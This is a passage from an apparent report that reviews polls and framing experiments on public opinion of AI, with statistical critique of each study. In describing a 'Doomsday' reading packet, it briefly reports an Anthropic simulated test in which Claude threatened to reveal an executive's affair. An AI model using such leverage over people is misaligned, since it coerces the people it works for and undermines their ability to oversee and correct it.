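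Some survey questions resemble the notices in the librarian's experiment. Research!America, a nonprofit that promotes medical research, asks people to choose between two statements. The first is that AI has "tremendous potential" for advances that will improve their lives. The second is that AI poses significant risks to quality of life, including job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data. The second may be easier to agree with because it lists specific harms, while the benefits in the first are vague. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that about 43% chose the first and 49% the second in January 2026, compared with 52% and 33% in 2020. The statements were the same in both years, so their wording can't explain the shift. Research!America attributes it to people learning more about AI, but the question doesn't measure what anyone has learned.

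Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) used a plainer statement, "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks", and gave respondents a neutral option. The table compares it with the other polls.

| Poll | What people judged | Favourable | Unfavourable | Both, neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | Products and services that use AI | 42% | 41% | 17% |
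| Second Raven, October 2025 | Products and services that use AI | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Pew, 2025 | Increased use of AI in daily life | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| Research!America, January 2026 | AI and their own quality of life | 43% | 49% | 9% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | AI's benefits against its risks | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | AI in their day-to-day lives | 34% | 53% | 13% |
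| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | AI and society | 42% | 57% | 1% |

A campaigner could cite the first row as evidence that the public is undecided, and an opponent could cite the third as evidence that it is alarmed. Only the two polls about products and services found more favourable answers than unfavourable ones. The polls also differ in date and recruitment method, so the table can't show how much of any gap is due to wording. Recruitment can make a large difference, which is why Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for. In one such poll, which Roser gives as an extreme example, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked randomly recruited people the same question, 3% agreed.

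Pollsters also influence answers through the definitions they give. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. They told respondents that some AI can work without human supervision and replace people in many tasks, and gave examples that included self-driving cars, face recognition and military programmes. They described generative AI, which produces text, images or music, more gently, as a tool for making original creations. For AI in general, 48.6% of respondents chose one of the two highest ratings for risk to society, and 25.5% chose one of the two highest benefit ratings. For generative AI, the shares were 40.3% and 21.7%. The same people rated both, so the samples can't explain the differences, but the technologies, the descriptions or both could.

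*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country study of support for regulation, gave people a balanced message before asking them to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals. The message described both the benefits and the risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. People then chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. Because everyone read the message, the study can't show what people would have chosen without it. The result does show that people can still put safety first just after reading about AI's benefits.

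### What a single scale hides

Most questions in these surveys ask people to weigh benefits against risks and give one answer. Suppose two people rate the benefits and the risks of AI separately, each from 1 (very small) to 7 (very large). Ana expects AI to cure diseases and also fears that it will escape human control, so she rates both at 6. Ben thinks AI is mostly hype and rates both at 2. On a single scale from "mostly risks" to "mostly benefits", both would choose the midpoint. In Pew's survey, Ana would say she is equally concerned and excited, and Ben might well choose the same answer because nothing else fits him better.

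Psychologists call Ana's state of mind ambivalence, meaning that she has strong reasons both for and against the same thing. In 1995 Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin published a way to calculate it, usually known as Griffin's formula:

Ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of a person's positive judgement and N is the strength of their negative one. The first part of the formula is the average of P and N, which is high when both judgements are strong. The second part subtracts the gap between P and N, because someone who sees far more benefit than risk is not very torn.

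| Visitor | Benefit (P) | Risk (N) | Benefit minus risk | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| An enthusiast | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

A single scale can miss the effect of a balanced message. If Ben reads the benefits-and-risks notice and believes all of it, both his ratings might rise from 2 to 6. He would have changed his mind about nearly everything in the notice but would still be at the midpoint of the single scale, so a researcher who used only that scale would conclude that the notice had done nothing. His score from the formula would rise from 2 to 6. However, the formula measures only whether a person holds strong opposing judgements, and someone with Ana's ratings may not feel uncomfortable about them.

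Calculating ambivalence requires both ratings from each person, so published totals aren't enough, but they can show that many people see both sides. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 85.6% of respondents rated AI as at least somewhat risky for society, and 75% rated it as at least somewhat beneficial. At least about 61% must therefore have given both answers (85.6 + 75 − 100). Many of them chose "somewhat" for at least one rating, so they are less ambivalent than Ana. Still, a majority of Americans already believed a mild version of the benefits-and-risks notice before seeing it.

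### Whether people who see more risk see less benefit

The affect heuristic, the idea that people judge risks and benefits from one general feeling, predicts that those who see more risk in AI will see less benefit. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found this pattern in Germany. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as making medical diagnoses, deciding how wars are fought or becoming a member of the family. Each of 1,100 people rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for personal risk, usefulness, likelihood and how good or bad the development would be.

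Across the 71 statements, those that people rated as riskier also tended to be rated as less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. People whose average risk ratings were higher also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. There were exceptions. For example, people on average rated AI making valuable art for sale as fairly safe but also fairly useless.

Part of the correlation across statements comes from how the researchers wrote them. Some describe a harm, such as "AI is misused by criminals", and others a benefit, such as "AI improves our health". Nearly everyone will rate the first as risky, and few will see a use in it. This problem affects the correlation across people less, but someone who happened to draw many statements about harms would still tend to report more risk and less benefit than someone who drew more about benefits.

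Even a perfect measurement of this correlation wouldn't show how a message changes beliefs. In the German data, older people saw more risk and less benefit, and people who were comfortable with new technology saw less risk and more benefit. If comfort with technology causes both judgements, a text about medical cures could convince nervous readers that AI is useful without making them more comfortable with technology, and their estimate of the risk wouldn't change. The affect heuristic predicts that the estimate would fall instead. Both explanations predict the correlation Brauner and colleagues found.

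In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to the Greek news report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (Gazzetta.gr). Here too, using AI may reassure people, or people who fear it may avoid it.

Brauner and colleagues also found that perceived benefit predicted people's overall verdict on a statement somewhat better than perceived risk did. They measured how the ratings were related when nobody had tried to change them, and a message may change one judgement much more easily than the other, so the finding doesn't show that advertisers should talk about benefits.

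### How much the issue matters to people

People can be worried about AI and still care more about other issues. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, and it often affects what politicians do more than opinion does.

Shortly before the congressional elections of November 2026, Pew Research Center asked registered voters which of 16 issues were very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh at 44%, while the economy ranked first at 84% and healthcare had 68% (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans. AI ranked fairly low overall even after the summer's warnings, though 44% is still a large share of voters.

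Other surveys make AI look far more important. In Quinnipiac's poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But the question mentions no other issue, so someone who prefers the candidate with stricter guardrails may still vote for an opponent because of taxes or healthcare.

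Chapman's list of fears is harder to reconcile with Pew's ranking, because it also compares AI with other problems. The fear that AI will harm politics came third, with about 52% of people afraid or very afraid, and the fear that it will hurt the economy came seventh, with about 50%. Gazzetta.gr notes that 2026 was the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI, so there is no earlier ranking to show a rise, although Marketplace presents the result as AI entering the top ten for the first time. The two surveys also differ in that Chapman's measures fear and Pew's measures importance to the vote. A voter may be very afraid of what AI will do to elections but see no candidate who would prevent it, and so have little reason to call AI important to their vote.

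Voters who call AI important may be thinking of local data centres rather than superintelligence. In Pew's survey, 61% disliked political leaders who support building data centres near where the respondents live, and 8% liked such leaders. Tim Malloy, a polling analyst at Quinnipiac, attributes local opposition to immediate concerns such as noise and energy use. To find out whether a warning about extinction makes people care more about extinction, a campaigner would have to ask about it separately, because answers to a general question about AI would also reflect anger about nearby data centres.

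## Experiments with texts that give only benefits or only risks

Randomised experiments can show how a text changes opinion, whereas polls can't show how much of Americans' wariness comes from what they have read about AI. Researchers have mostly used one-sided texts, but the results help to predict what a balanced text would do. For instance, if reading a page of benefits didn't change people's opinions, adding benefits to a warning would probably do little to reduce the warning's effect.

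### A benefits article and a risks article

In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave one group of Americans a 426-word article about the benefits of AI and another group a 405-word article about its risks. A control group got neither. They published the results in *Science Communication* as *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2025). The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's on seven-point scales.

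| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable beliefs about AI's impact | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Trust in science | no significant change | −0.22 |

The risks article changed beliefs about AI twice as much as the benefits article did. It changed support for regulation much less than it changed beliefs. A reader who comes to think worse of AI may already have wanted regulation, or may doubt that the government would regulate it well.

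The fall in trust in science could be a problem for campaigners, who often rely on scientists to deliver their warnings. The experiment doesn't show why trust fell, but readers may have blamed scientists for creating AI.

The comparison with the control group has a weakness. Palm and colleagues removed people who went through the text too fast, but only from the two groups that got an article. That left 1,330 people in the control group, and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the three groups started out about equal in size, the researchers dropped more than a third of the people who were given an article.

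Suppose the librarian counts only visitors who stood at the risks-only notice for at least 20 seconds. They may be older than the rest, less busy, or more interested in AI. The group that read about opening hours still includes visitors who were in a hurry. Some of the difference between the two groups could then come from who stayed to read, despite the coin toss.

A small bias of this kind could account for the whole difference in strength between the two articles. If the careful readers already rated AI 0.2 points lower than the average participant, the risks article would have lowered their rating by 0.60 rather than 0.80, and the benefits article would have raised it by 0.60 rather than 0.40, so the two would be equally strong. If the careful readers had instead started 0.2 points higher, the risks article would have lowered their rating by 1.00 and the benefits article would have raised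 it by 0.20, making the risks article five times as strong.

The gap of 1.20 points between the two message groups is more reliable, because the researchers removed fast readers from both. So the experiment gives good evidence that the choice of article matters, at least for people who read it properly, but weaker evidence about which article had the larger effect. The published text also has identical coefficients for two different outcomes, which could be a coincidence but looks like a copying error.

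### Saving energy and using it

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, handled exclusions more evenly. They removed the fastest 5% of people from every group, including the control group. They had also planned to remove anyone who couldn't say at the end what the study was about, but they relaxed this rule because people in the control group, who had read no text, tended to give different wrong answers from the others. The original rule would have excluded another 111 people and left the results much the same.

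The 2,142 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Some read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and could help cut carbon emissions by up to 90% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. Others read that using AI in every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland consumes, and that AI worldwide might come to need as much as Sweden or Argentina. Neither text was about superintelligence.

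The table shows the control group's average and the effect of each text. Most of the scales run from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Control group | Benefits text | Risks text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 (borderline) |
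| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Expected future use of chatbots | 25.9 | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | −47.3 | +8.0 | −4.1 (not significant) |

The risks text again had the larger effect on beliefs about the environment, but the benefits text had the larger effect on views on subsidies. The benefits text also made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, while the risks text had no significant effect on interest in any of these. Only the risks text changed people's expected use of chatbots and their opinion of what AI will do to humanity, lowering both.

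Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the subject of each text may explain this pattern. The benefits text was about buildings, and it most affected answers about heating, cooling and appliances. The risks text was about AI more generally and named ChatGPT, and it most affected answers about chatbots and AI as a whole. A text about the benefits of chatbots might have raised people's expected use of them.

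Chatbot subscriptions are an exception. People who had read about efficient buildings became somewhat more willing to pay for a chatbot, although the text never mentioned one. The researchers think consumers group these different technologies together as "AI". The affect heuristic would also predict this result, since a good feeling about one kind of AI could carry over to another. But it would then be odd that the benefits text didn't improve people's opinion of AI's effect on humanity.

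The effect on support for environmental rules is uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction of each change in advance. The rise after the risks text is significant by that test, but not quite by the more common two-sided test (p = 0.053). The fall in support for subsidies after the risks text is also uncertain, because it shrinks to 3.6 points and is no longer significant without adjustments for factors such as age, income and earlier use of AI.

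Readers understood that the texts were one-sided. When asked what effect AI had on the environment according to the text, they gave average answers above +70 for the benefits text and below −70 for the risks text. Their own beliefs moved much less, to about +29 and −21. They seem to have treated each text as one piece of evidence among others.

People who read either text also felt 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that many had never thought about how AI could both save energy and use a lot of it. So a one-sided text doesn't necessarily make people overconfident, although feeling less informed doesn't prove that they learned what the text left out.

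The researchers also attributed half of each kind of text to a scientist and half to a news article, which made almost no difference. A campaigner who has to choose between finding a prestigious source and a relevant fact might do better with the fact, at least when the available sources are all respectable.

### Politicians' promises about jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested messages about jobs on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician said automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them. In the pessimistic one, the politician said they would worsen working conditions and destroy jobs, and promised to protect workers.

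In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7. The researchers also asked people to write down their reasons, and an AI model sorted the answers into categories. After the pessimistic statement, the share of people who mentioned job losses was 12.1 points higher than in the control group. After the optimistic statement, that share was 2.9 points lower than in the control group, and the share who gave reasons for leaving AI to the market was 8.3 points higher.

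Each statement combined a claim about AI with a promise, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Someone who reads the pessimistic statement may want intervention because jobs are in danger, or because a politician has just described a reasonable way to help. The optimistic statement is harder to interpret because its good news gives people less reason to want intervention, but it also promises an intervention, and these effects could partly cancel out.

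The effects on support for specific policies were less predictable. Each statement slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and spending on education. Reading about AI, even in an optimistic text, may be enough to make people think that the government should prepare for it. But a tax on robots was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, and the optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points.

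Battiston and colleagues also gave people the chance to sign a real petition on Change.org. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one, and the optimistic statement lowered this by about 3 percentage points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only around 3% signed. Experiments that measure only intentions could therefore greatly exaggerate how much a message leads to action.

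### Whether bad news is stronger than good news

In all three experiments, the main result was larger for the risks text. This may be because people give more weight to bad news than to good news. If so, a message with equal amounts of each should leave readers more worried than before. Alternatively, these particular warnings may have been better written, more surprising or more relevant to the question than the benefits texts.

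Chance is a third possibility, and a more serious one than the separate results suggest. Each experiment measures both effects against the same control group. If that group happens to contain a few too many people who like AI, the benefits text will look weaker than it is, and the risks text stronger. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the risks text changed beliefs about the environment by 8.9 points more than the benefits text did, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the margin of error at about 11 points either way. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the difference is 4.1 percentage points and the margin is about the same size.

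Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference of 0.40 that Palm and colleagues found. If answers on their scale had a standard deviation of about 1.5, the margin of error would be about 0.2. But that calculation does not account for the removal of fast readers, which could produce the same difference in a sample of any size.

Some of the asymmetry could come from how much room people had to change their answers. This explains little of Brodeur's result, because the control group was near the middle of the scale. In the jobs experiment, it should have favoured the optimistic statement, since 64% of people could stop wanting intervention and only 36% could start. The pessimistic statement still had the larger effect, which is some evidence that bad news has a stronger effect than good news. But a warning also gives politicians a problem to solve, so asking whether they should intervene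 may favour warnings.

Battiston and colleagues found that people reacted more to whichever statement, optimistic or pessimistic, went against their initial view of these technologies. If this holds for other texts, an article about AI's benefits should have a larger effect on a worried public than on a hopeful one. Americans may have become more worried in 2026, so the two-to-one ratio that Palm and colleagues found in May 2024 could be out of date.

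Research on other subjects gives some support to the idea that bad news affects people more than good news. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review by Homar and Cvelbar of 47 studies of environmental messages. Messages about environmental harm had more effect on what people reported about themselves, including their attitudes. The studies used different texts, so one unusually effective warning can't account for the result. But environmental damage is a more familiar danger than AI, and people may react differently to a danger few have experienced.

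A better test for AI would use many benefits texts and many risks texts, matched in pairs for length, vividness and how much of the information is new to readers. Palm and colleagues used one article of each kind, so their result is decent evidence about those two articles, subject to the problem with the fast readers, but weak evidence about warnings in general. It gives the librarian little reason to assume that her sentence about biological weapons will outweigh her sentence about cancer.

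### A reading packet about catastrophe

The warnings in the last two experiments were about electricity and jobs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about catastrophe. Their main question was whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes people's opinions of it, and they found little sign that it does. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group the catastrophe warning, which they called the "Doomsday" packet.

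The packet contained seven to eight pages of excerpts from three pieces. The first was an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The second was a *New York Times* story about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google and warned of the dangers. The third was an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The participants were Americans without a background in computer science. They took part between January and May 2026 and answered questions before and after reading. Of the 100 people who got this packet, 97 passed a reading test.

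Hou and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after reading. Afterward, people thought worse of AI's impact on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The evidence was strongest for the first of these changes. It was unclear whether people became more afraid of losing control of AI.

The before-and-after comparison is flawed for two of these results because only the question about AI's impact on society was the same both times. On safety testing, people first answered questions about whether testing could eliminate flaws, stop hackers and protect people from harm, and later about preventing misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Someone could give a lower answer the second time just because the new questions were about harder problems.

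The study's other participants help to solve this, because they answered the same questions but read neutral explanations of AI. Some read about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. The table shows each group's average change on five-point scales, combining the versions with and without human terms.

| Outcome | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets on language models | Neutral packets on recommendation systems |
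|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of AI's impact on society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |

Confidence in safety testing rose among people who read a neutral packet, so the new questions don't explain why it fell in the Doomsday group. If anything, the fall of 0.32 understates the Doomsday packet's effect, because that group ended up about 0.54 lower than readers of the neutral packets on language models.

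The comparison also changes how to interpret the result on loss of control. Agreement fell slightly among people who had read the Doomsday packet, even though it described AI systems seeking power, but it fell more in every other group. The drop followed a change to more extreme statements. Before reading, people judged statements such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions, and afterwards that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off.

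This suggests that the packet did make people more afraid of losing control, despite the inconclusive result within the group. The size of the effect is uncertain. The gap is 0.21 points compared with the neutral packets on language models and 0.58 compared with those on recommendation systems. The language model packets are the fairer comparison, since people who have just read about film recommendations may picture a rather harmless kind of AI when a question mentions "AI systems". By a rough calculation, the margin of error for the 0.21-point gap is nearly as large as the gap itself.

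The packet seems to have changed only the beliefs it addressed, rather than making people more pessimistic about everything. On an overall measure of whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other human workers, the evidence favoured no change. This pattern fits the results on energy better than it fits the idea that a single general feeling controls every judgement of AI.

The packet was also much longer and more demanding than most campaign material. Participants were paid $16.50 and had to answer comprehension questions after each piece. A person who sees the librarian's 46-word notice in passing would probably react less, and so might someone who already knew the arguments. But the participants read the packet in 2026, after several years of public argument about AI, and a warning could still change their minds.

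### The same news as progress or as risk

In most of these experiments, the benefits text and the risks text contained different facts. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments, run in Germany in August 2025, in which the texts gave the same news with different emphasis.

In one experiment, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. Some read a version that stressed progress, such as AI's usefulness to society and its role in supporting people. Others read one that stressed uncertainty, possible harm and who would be accountable. People who read the progress version trusted the AI more. This agrees with the finding of Bingaman and colleagues, who used frames only a sentence long.

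In the other experiment, 868 people read about AI and labour shortages, again with the emphasis on either progress or risk. They then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject, devices that connect the brain to a computer, and rated the chatbot. The emphasis had no direct effect on the ratings, but it seems to have affected them indirectly, because people who read the progress version were less afraid, and less fearful people rated the chatbot more favourably.

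That indirect route is less certain than the result of the first experiment because the researchers randomly assigned which articles people read, but not how afraid they felt. People who are naturally calm may both feel less afraid after reading and enjoy using chatbots more, without one causing the other. Silva Luna and colleagues also warn that their samples were probably too small to detect weak indirect effects reliably.

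A message may mainly affect opinions about its own subject, which would explain the different results. An article about a medical chatbot changed trust in that kind of AI, while an article about labour shortages did little to change how people judged a conversation about brain implants. Direct experience may also have mattered, because people who have used a chatbot for several minutes have their own evidence about whether it is useful and rely less on an article they read beforehand. Nobody can yet try out superintelligence, so people's opinions of it may depend more on what they read.

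Neither experiment had a group that read a neutral article. The difference in trust could therefore come from the progress version raising it, the risk version lowering it, or both, so the study can't show whether bad news has a stronger effect than good news. Silva Luna and colleagues describe the effects as modest.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

The table below converts the main results to Cohen's d. The values for Palm and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 1.5, and the others are estimated from the published figures. The table leaves out the Doomsday packet because changes within the same people aren't directly comparable with the other results.

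| Outcome | Benefits text | Risks text |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about AI's impact (Palm and colleagues) | 0.27 | −0.53 |
| Beliefs about AI and the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | 0.35 | −0.51 |
| Support for regulation (Palm and colleagues) | not significant | 0.14 |
| Support for environmental rules (Brodeur and colleagues) | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Belief that politicians should intervene (Battiston and colleagues) | −0.05 | 0.14 |

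One-sided texts have a small to medium effect on what people believe about AI and a much smaller effect on what they want the government to do. With d = 0.51, a randomly chosen reader of the risks text would view AI's environmental impact more negatively than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 64% of the time. With d = 0.14, the reader would favour regulation more than the control group member about 54% of the time.

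Support for policy may change less because so many people already want regulation, or because views about government are older and firmer than views about AI. In either case, campaigners who measure a warning's success by how worried people become will overestimate how much it has increased support for a law.

The effects on beliefs are larger than the average gain of 0.16 that O'Keefe found from answering objections. This is to be expected, because O'Keefe compared two persuasive messages, while these experiments compared a persuasive message with none. An experiment comparing the librarian's risks-only and balanced notices would therefore need far more people than one comparing either notice with a text about opening hours.

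Little is known about how long the effects last. The Doomsday readers answered the final questions straight after reading, and participants took an average of 38 minutes to complete the whole task. People in the first German experiment finished in about nine minutes. Brodeur and colleagues leave the question of duration to future research, and Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure over a longer time could have different effects from a single session.

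Chong and Druckman's work on other subjects suggests that much of the effect would fade within weeks, especially if people then met an opposing message. The Pew surveys are consistent with this, since average concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023. If a single article could lastingly change opinion by half a standard deviation, three years of alarming and hopeful news should have caused large swings, though the two kinds of news may have cancelled out.

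## Experiments that present both sides

Researchers have rarely shown the same people both positive and negative messages about AI. The clearest test dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and used one sentence for each side. The main evidence on arguments about whether AI could end humanity is an informal poll with a puzzling result.

### One hopeful sentence and one alarming one

Bingaman and colleagues ran their experiment in a survey of 1,936 American adults, drawn from a panel built to represent the country, from 17 to 27 March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI as computers that make decisions and think in ways similar to people. One group also read that, according to some, AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another also read that, according to some, AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A further group read both sentences in random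 order, and the control group read only the definition.

Participants then rated their support for developing AI, for public funding of AI research and for banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, where higher numbers mean more support for AI.

| Sentence shown | People | Average support | Difference from control group |
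|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 504 | 2.59 | +0.09 |
| Danger | 490 | 2.41 | −0.09 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 | +0.05 |
| Neither (control group) | 469 | 2.50 | |

Only the progress and danger groups differed significantly from each other, and the difference was small (d = 0.17). The article gives an overall average of 2.65, which is higher than any group's average. This looks like a misprint, because the article's other statistics imply an overall average of about 2.5.

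The group that read both sentences did not differ significantly from any other group. The experiment was too small to show that a balanced message has no effect, or that it works as well as a warning.

### What the experiment could detect

A common rule of thumb gives the smallest effect that an experiment will find 80% of the time:

Smallest detectable d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each group. The square root is roughly the standard error of d, which measures how much d would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment. A result usually counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 from zero, 80% of experiments will produce a significant result.

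With about 480 people per group, the smallest effect the experiment could detect was 2.8 × √(2/480) = 0.18, so the groups were just about large enough to find the difference between the hopeful sentence and the alarming one.

Suppose people who read both sentences end up halfway between the two groups that read only one. They would then differ from each of those groups by half of 0.17, or 0.085. To detect an effect that small 80% of the time, researchers would need 2 × (2.8/0.085)², or about 2,170 people per group. With 480 per group, they would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Bingaman and colleagues also used a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms when comparing six pairs of groups, which lowers the chance to about 9%.

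Compared with the control group, reading both sentences probably changed average support by somewhere between a fall of 0.06 points and a rise of 0.16. The pair is therefore unlikely to have moved average support by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

We can learn more from the same data by comparing everyone who read the progress sentence, whether or not they also read the danger sentence, with everyone who didn't, because this comparison uses all 1,936 people. The progress sentence raised support by 0.09 points alone and by 0.14 points beside the danger sentence. The average is about 0.12 points (d = 0.13), and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 experiments. The danger sentence lowered support by 0.09 points alone and by 0.04 points beside the progress sentence, and the average of these two effects could easily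 be due to chance.

This comparison suggests that a hopeful sentence makes people slightly friendlier to AI even when it appears beside a warning of extinction. If the warning had cancelled the hopeful sentence's effect, people who read both would have averaged about 2.41, like those who read only the warning. The comparison needs confirmation because the researchers didn't plan it and it uses rounded averages.

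The weighted-sum model and the affect heuristic both predict that the hopeful sentence will raise support for AI, but they disagree about whether it will make AI seem safer. The researchers asked only about support, so these results don't show whether AI seemed safer.

### Pictures, order and differences between people

About three-quarters of the participants also saw pictures. Some saw an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, others two friendly-looking robots, and others murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they seemed to change the effect of the text. Support ranged from 2.22 among people who read the danger sentence beside the film villains to 2.70 among those who read the progress sentence beside the Amazon and Siri images.

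That gap of 0.48 points is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Chance would produce a gap of about 0.29 even if neither the text nor the pictures had any effect. The statistical test still showed that the combination of text and picture mattered, so part of the gap is probably real. A balanced notice placed under a picture of a killer robot may therefore convey a less balanced message than intended.

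The order of the two sentences made no significant difference. Only about 240 people read them in each order, though, so the experiment could have missed any effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result is also little evidence about people who encounter the two sides weeks apart, as in Chong and Druckman's later work on competing frames.

The text's effect varied with gender and with how often people attended religious services, but the researchers found no difference in its effect between Democrats and Republicans. Based on Kahan's nanotechnology study, one would expect a political divide. However, Kahan sorted people by cultural outlook, which party membership captures only roughly, and in 2020 the parties were not yet arguing much about AI.

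American opinion of AI has also changed since then. The control group in March 2020 leaned slightly towards supporting AI, whereas most Americans in autumn 2026 have an unfavourable opinion of it. The results of Battiston and colleagues suggest that the hopeful half of a balanced message might have more effect now. But people who have heard both sides for years may hardly react to one more sentence.

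### Competing tweets about AI art

In *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues used real tweets instead of invented sentences. They surveyed 1,035 Americans between 8 and 18 December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and asked about programs that generate images. About 200 people saw each tweet, and a control group saw none.

In the favourable tweet, the founder of an AI image company called his pictures "real art" and described the work that had gone into them. In one critical tweet, an artist was "extremely concerned" about a program whose pictures looked entirely human-made. The other, from CNN, reported that artists were furious to find their work had been used to train AI. The two-sided message was a *New York Times* tweet about an AI-generated picture that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Other artists accused the winner of cheating, and he replied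 that he had broken no rules.

The table shows how each group differed from the control group on two scales from 0 to 4.

| Tweet | Support for AI art | Belief that AI will take artists' jobs and steal their styles |
|---|---|---|
| "Real art" | +0.23 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| A worried artist | −0.28 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Furious artists | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
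| Both sides | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

People who saw the two-sided tweet supported AI art significantly less than people who saw the favourable one, by 0.31 points. Their support was close to the control group's. Brewer and colleagues see this as consistent with the theory that competing frames cancel out.

The experiment supports that theory only weakly. With groups of this size, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.28 standard deviations, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of the two-sided tweet. They also didn't report a comparison between the two-sided tweet and the worried artist's. Based on the published figures, people who saw the two-sided tweet were about 0.20 points more supportive than those who saw the artist's, with a margin of error of about 0.18.

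The two-sided tweet also did not combine the content of the other tweets. It had its own picture, came from a different source and concerned a quarrel over one competition. Readers could learn from it that artists were angry, but not that AI might help people make art or put artists out of work. Bingaman and colleagues, by contrast, showed one group the same two sentences that the other groups read separately, so any difference must come from the combination. Real tweets do have the advantage that people actually see them outside experiments.

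The state-fair tweet also shows how the two meanings of balance can overlap. It is an argument-and-counterargument message in that it contains an accusation of cheating and a denial. But the researchers measured support for AI art in general, and someone can accept the winner's defence and still dislike the technology that made his picture.

Support for AI art was almost unrelated to the belief that AI would take jobs and steal styles (r = −0.05), which suggests that people don't judge AI from a single general feeling. People who followed technology news closely scored 0.69 points higher on support and 0.42 points higher on the negative beliefs than people who didn't follow it at all. They may have learned about benefits and harms from the same coverage, although people who already had strong views about AI may choose to read more about it. Brauner's German survey found a strong negative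 correlation between perceived risk and benefit, so the lack of correlation here may be specific to art, where an enthusiast can readily agree that illustrators will lose work.

### Why newer experiments say little about balance

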